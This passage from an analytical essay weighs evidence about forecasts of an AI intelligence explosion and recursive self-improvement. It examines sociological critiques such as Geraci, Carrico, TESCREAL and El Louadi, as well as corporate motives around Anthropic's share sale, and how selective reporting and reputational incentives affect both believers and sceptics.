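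Signed statements, such as the September 2026 paper by Chan, Hinton and colleagues, are another kind of evidence. Unlike anonymous respondents, Chan, Hinton and their colleagues have put their reputations at risk, and they give reasons that others can check. Some of them even work for companies whose research they want governments to be able to pause. But a list of names doesn't show how many equally qualified people would have refused to sign, so a good survey is a better guide to how common a view is.

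News reports can also make a careful statement sound stronger. The Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) first says that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion. It mentions only further down that the paper it reports on describes one as far from certain.

The 2009 AAAI panel was also a hand-picked group of eminent researchers, and it came to nearly the opposite view. Anyone who relies on the opinions of famous researchers in 2026 has to explain why those of the 2009 panel should count for less. The best explanation is that AI has improved enormously since then, but that argument rests on evidence and is just as strong without the researchers' endorsement.

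## What the sociology of the belief can and cannot show

Some critics study the people who believe in a singularity instead of testing their forecasts. They explain the belief as a religion without a god, an ideology that serves the powerful, or a sales pitch. Even if any of these explanations is right about many believers, AI might still automate AI research.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most careful comparison with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he named three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books, especially those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They write that people are trapped in bodies that learn slowly,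 forget quickly and die, but that technology will soon create a world of intelligent machines, which people will enter by copying their minds into computers. They also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them accurately enough.

Kurzweil himself has invited the comparison with religion. He calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion, as Geraci (2010) points out in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Geraci also tried to find out how far the ideas had spread. In his survey, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. But when he visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims. He concluded that robotics research mostly doesn't depend on them.

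Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the West's apocalyptic traditions. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas allow a robot to be in some way sacred without promising anyone an escape from the body. Two cultures are too few to establish a cause. A better test would compare AI researchers from different religious backgrounds who have seen the same evidence. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali objects that Geraci overlooks race, and suggests that apocalyptic talk about AI helps to preserve white dominance. The two scholars give different causes for the same belief, and neither explanation shows whether the forecasts are right.

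In 2010 Geraci deliberately left open whether the promises were plausible. In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he argued that the religious parallels make them less likely to come true. No apocalyptic vision has come true yet, and in 2018 the future Moravec predicted seemed hardly closer than it had in the 1980s.

This argument depends on which past forecasts we count. The singularity's chances are poor if we group it with religious prophecies, but forecasts that extend a measured trend have a mixed record, and Geraci accepts that this method is at least more promising than a vision in the night. He still seems right about copying minds into computers. But the automation, feedback and transformation steps don't require anyone to copy a mind, live forever or raise the dead, and machines have come much closer to doing intellectual work since he wrote. His parallels fit Kurzweil's books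 far better than they fit a forecast about how fast an AI company can improve its software.

### Carrico and the genetic fallacy

Dale Carrico, who teaches political theory, attacked singularitarians on his blog for what he called their "superlative" view of technology. In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), he explained that he meant treating technology as a force that acts by itself and has a "sublime significance". He did not apply the term to a belief in big changes, which he shared. He thought people with the superlative view borrow religious imagery, look to technology for the deeper meaning that others find in religion, are prone to groupthink, and tend to despise the body and other people's ways of life.

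Carrico's evidence was his own reading of what singularitarians wrote. A commenter who agreed with him added that members of their mailing lists ignored or shouted down technical criticism. Carrico declined to argue about technical questions, which he compared to monks debating how many angels fit on a pinhead. He was more worried that talk of a distant, world-changing machine distracts people from today's choices about technology and encourages them to leave those choices to an elite. Such talk could have these effects even if the forecasts were correct.

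Nick Tarleton, a singularitarian, replied that ideas that sound religious are usually wrong, but that "reality is under no obligation" to follow this rule. He said that how likely a small group is to build a powerful AI is largely a technical question, and that studying the psychology of the people who ask it cannot answer it. Another commenter asked Carrico what year it would first have been useful to discuss nuclear weapons in public.

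Tarleton was objecting to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it resembled the biblical creation, but Lemaître's religion was not evidence for or against it. In the 1960s, astronomers found the faint radiation that such a beginning should have left behind, and most physicists accepted the theory, now called the Big Bang.

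Carrico's argument was stronger in 2007, when he could fairly say that few people outside a small subculture took these ideas seriously. Nine economists have since modelled the feedback step, and in METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them say they want to know whether to expect AI progress to accelerate. Their interest doesn't make the forecasts true, but critics can no longer dismiss the subject as marginal.

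### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader charge about ideology. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to minds or bodies that go beyond human ones. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the thesis that much of the motivation for building general AI comes from the eugenics tradition of Britain and the United States, and that racism, sexism and other attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement.

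*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes a paper by Gebru and Torres, who read the writings of leading figures in the seven movements the acronym covers, used investigative reporting to trace money and personal connections, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that all seven movements have ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. The movements also share members, billionaire donors, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief that either paradise or doom is coming.

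The ideologies do share members, and Yudkowsky alone fits most of the seven labels. But Gebru and Torres also say that these ideologies drive the race to build general AI, even though not everyone in the race holds them. Shared members and donors are weak evidence for that claim. Companies might race just as hard for profit, or because they fear being overtaken. To test the claim, we would need to know what they would have done without the ideology.

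Brennan makes some of the strongest criticism in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, but thinks the label does help outsiders. For example, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan's objection is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become more than human. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI could drive humanity extinct within 30 years.

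Others object to the method. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defend a left-wing futurism and compare the thesis to a conspiracy theory; they discussed their view on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). *Against TESCREALISM* points out that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their language to twentieth-century Christian arguments about history and progress. If a view's ancestry could refute it, both sides would be wrong. Francis Galton, whose work began the eugenics movement, also developed correlation and regression, and nobody rejects those methods because of him.

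Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on the belief's origins. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, but can't design adequate tests for one that is supposed to do anything. This is a good reason to doubt that general AI will be safe, but not to doubt that someone will build it.

### "Sixty years without empirical validation"

El Louadi (2025) says in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that talk of superintelligence works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from the few companies that control most of the world's computing power. He adds an empirical argument, that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. Some of his premises have held up poorly since the paper was written in November 2025.

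| El Louadi's claim | Position a year later |
|---|---|
| No AI has improved itself for long without people | Still true on the public evidence |
| People devised every major advance in AI design | Largely still true, though AI now helps with the work |
| Self-improvement has no current effect | Overtaken: METR thinks AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic |
| AI progress shows no acceleration | Overtaken on several measures |
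| Generative models remain narrow | Overtaken: the same general-purpose models now write software and solve hard mathematical problems |

El Louadi's claim about acceleration was already doubtful when he made it. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets. A temporary burst would show that progress doesn't follow El Louadi's smooth curve, but it wouldn't show that AI can sustain its own improvement.

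El Louadi also argues that research is bringing diminishing returns. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so once a model scores 90, the next can gain at most 10 points, however much better it is. Progress can also accelerate while costs rise, as it did with computer chips.

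Sixty years without an explosion are weak evidence against one. Good predicted an explosion once machines could design better machines, and for most of that time machines could do almost none of that work. Suppose a believer had given an explosion a 5 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2025, and a sceptic had given it none. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right should now lower their confidence in the believer only from 50 to about 49 per cent. The sixty years are stronger evidence against Good's own forecast, because its date has passed. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

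El Louadi says that fear of superintelligence diverts money and regulators' attention from unemployment, bias and concentrated power. That claim needs its own evidence, but he doesn't measure how much of either is diverted. Concerns about superintelligence and concentrated power can also support each other, because a company whose AI rapidly improved itself would have far more power than any company has now. His warning that investors may be overpaying for AI hardware is better supported, but a financial bubble can form around a technology that works. British railways changed the country even though many investors lost money on them in the 1840s.

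### The week of the share sale

The commercial charge is that people who sell AI profit when others expect it to transform the world. Salvaggio published his essay on claims of recursive self-improvement on 17 November 2026, the day before Anthropic planned to launch its share sale at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He noted that Anthropic had publicised how much of its code Claude wrote, that METR had then reported faster progress at the company, and that Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence. Well-known commentators had responded by predicting that self-improvement would arrive sooner. *RSI Is the New AGI* also traces the phrase's sudden popularity on social media to Anthropic's report on its own productivity.

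Salvaggio calls METR's assessment "commissioned by Anthropic" and says that METR has close ties to the industry. "Commissioned" gives the wrong impression, because METR took no payment for the assessment. But METR does have ties to the industry, and it acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

Salvaggio's technical objections don't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that many recent gains came from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that such training may not teach a model to direct research. He cites a study from the summer in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who had submitted the papers graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they didn't respond properly to feedback or recognise when an approach had failed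 and they needed to start again. Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can supply enough variety, and compares them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

The study is good evidence that AI could not yet run a research project in mid-2026, and Anthropic's sale of shares does not weaken that evidence. The study is less informative about how long AI will remain unable to do so.

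### Believers with nothing to sell

Profit can't explain where the idea came from. Good described the intelligence explosion decades before there was an AI industry of any size, and Vinge thought such an explosion might end the human era. Profit also can't explain why Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, expects superintelligence as readily as Andreessen, who invests in it. Commercial interest may well explain why so many people are hearing about the idea now.

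People can have a stake in a belief without owning shares. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years would be embarrassed to withdraw the warning, and organisations that study the danger need donors who believe in it. Companies' warnings are especially hard to interpret. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks it and its rivals should get ready to slow down together in case AI starts designing the next generation of AI. This could cost Anthropic a great deal. But a slowdown by every company could also protect one that was already ahead, and the warning advertises how powerful Anthropic's products may become. A company's warning would be more convincing if the company slowed down on its own.

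The believers' fear is good evidence against the charge of wishful thinking. It is weaker evidence against the comparison with religion, since apocalyptic religions have always offered terror as well as hope. Gebru and Torres count both hope and fear as signs of the same ideology, but if both confirm the diagnosis, no believer's attitude could count against it.

How believers treat evidence is a better test. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates later as well as earlier. In *wunan's Shortform*, a discussion on a site where many people take these scenarios seriously, participants considered Anthropic's report that its heaviest AI users estimated their own uplift at a median of 2 and a mean above 3. True believers would probably have welcomed these figures, but one commenter didn't believe them because METR's first trial had shown how badly people judge their own speed.

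### When origins do matter

People's motives matter a great deal when we have to take their word for something, but hardly at all when they publish a proof, because readers can check the proof themselves. When we rely on someone's word, we have to judge how much more likely they would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose we put the chance that AI has greatly sped up a company's research at 25 per cent. If the company would announce this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise our estimate only to 33 per cent. Suppose instead that the announcement comes from a rival that is reluctant to admit it, and that would do so 50 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. Our estimate should then rise to 77 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate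 why an interested party's statement is weak evidence but not worthless.

Motives also matter when somebody chooses which results the public sees. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent measures of research speed, and research has not sped up. If each measure has a 5 per cent chance of showing an acceleration by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If the company published only that measure, it would mislead readers without reporting a false number. The company can avoid this by announcing in advance which measures it will publish.

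METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Anthropic used this evidence to reassure people. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that it overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before being fully automated. A reader who knew only that AI companies like to exaggerate would have checked whether the report overstated the chance of acceleration, and could have missed that it understated it.

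The same caution applies to what Anthropic removed from METR's later assessment and to surveys of its staff. It applies much less to a computer-checked proof or to the public records of discoveries that METR has examined, because anyone can look at those.

### The same questions for sceptics

People often reject a claim because it sounds absurd. Like Tarleton's rule about religious-sounding ideas, this shortcut saves time and is usually right, but it works worst for new technology, which tends to sound strange before it exists. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the Moon.

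Concern for professional reputation can discourage belief in a singularity as well as encourage it. One academic told Field and colleagues that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot, which is a reason to stay quiet. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. Geraci found that most contributors thought a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of them believed this was centuries away at the earliest. Fifteen years later, the researchers in Grace's survey gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task within a few decades. The contributors may have been giving their honest judgement, but respectable opinion at the time also made it safer for their reputations to say "centuries".

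People can also benefit from dismissing singularity scenarios. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if legislators think of superintelligence as science fiction. People whose work AI threatens have a reason to hope it can't replace them. Campaigners against surveillance or bias compete with AI safety groups for money and attention, and a writer with a large sceptical readership may lose subscribers by changing sides.

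None of this refutes the sceptics. The strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions change slowly depends on its evidence, not on who benefits from it. But a critic who discounts Anthropic's forecasts because of its share price should also discount a sceptic's unsupported assurance that nothing much will happen.

### Breathless prose

Critics often call singularity forecasts breathless, and many are. The complaint is fair when the writing distracts readers from the evidence, and Carrico was right to worry about how such writing affects public decisions. But the complaint is about style. Readers can test whether it also applies to the content by setting aside the excited language and checking whether the forecast still gives a date, a threshold and a probability.

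Kurzweil writes that the "dumb" matter of the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", a claim that leaves hardly anything to check once the adjectives are removed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sounds just as excited in a passage that *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable* quotes. He calls AI doing AI research without people "a big deal" and says he doesn't know how to wrap his head around it. But he also defines it as an AI that could plausibly build its own successor, and gives it a probability of at least 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

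A calm tone can hide the lack of a forecast. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes soberly that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". That sentence will still be hard to fault if AI companies need people to build their models at the end of 2028, whereas Clark will have been wrong about something he called likely.
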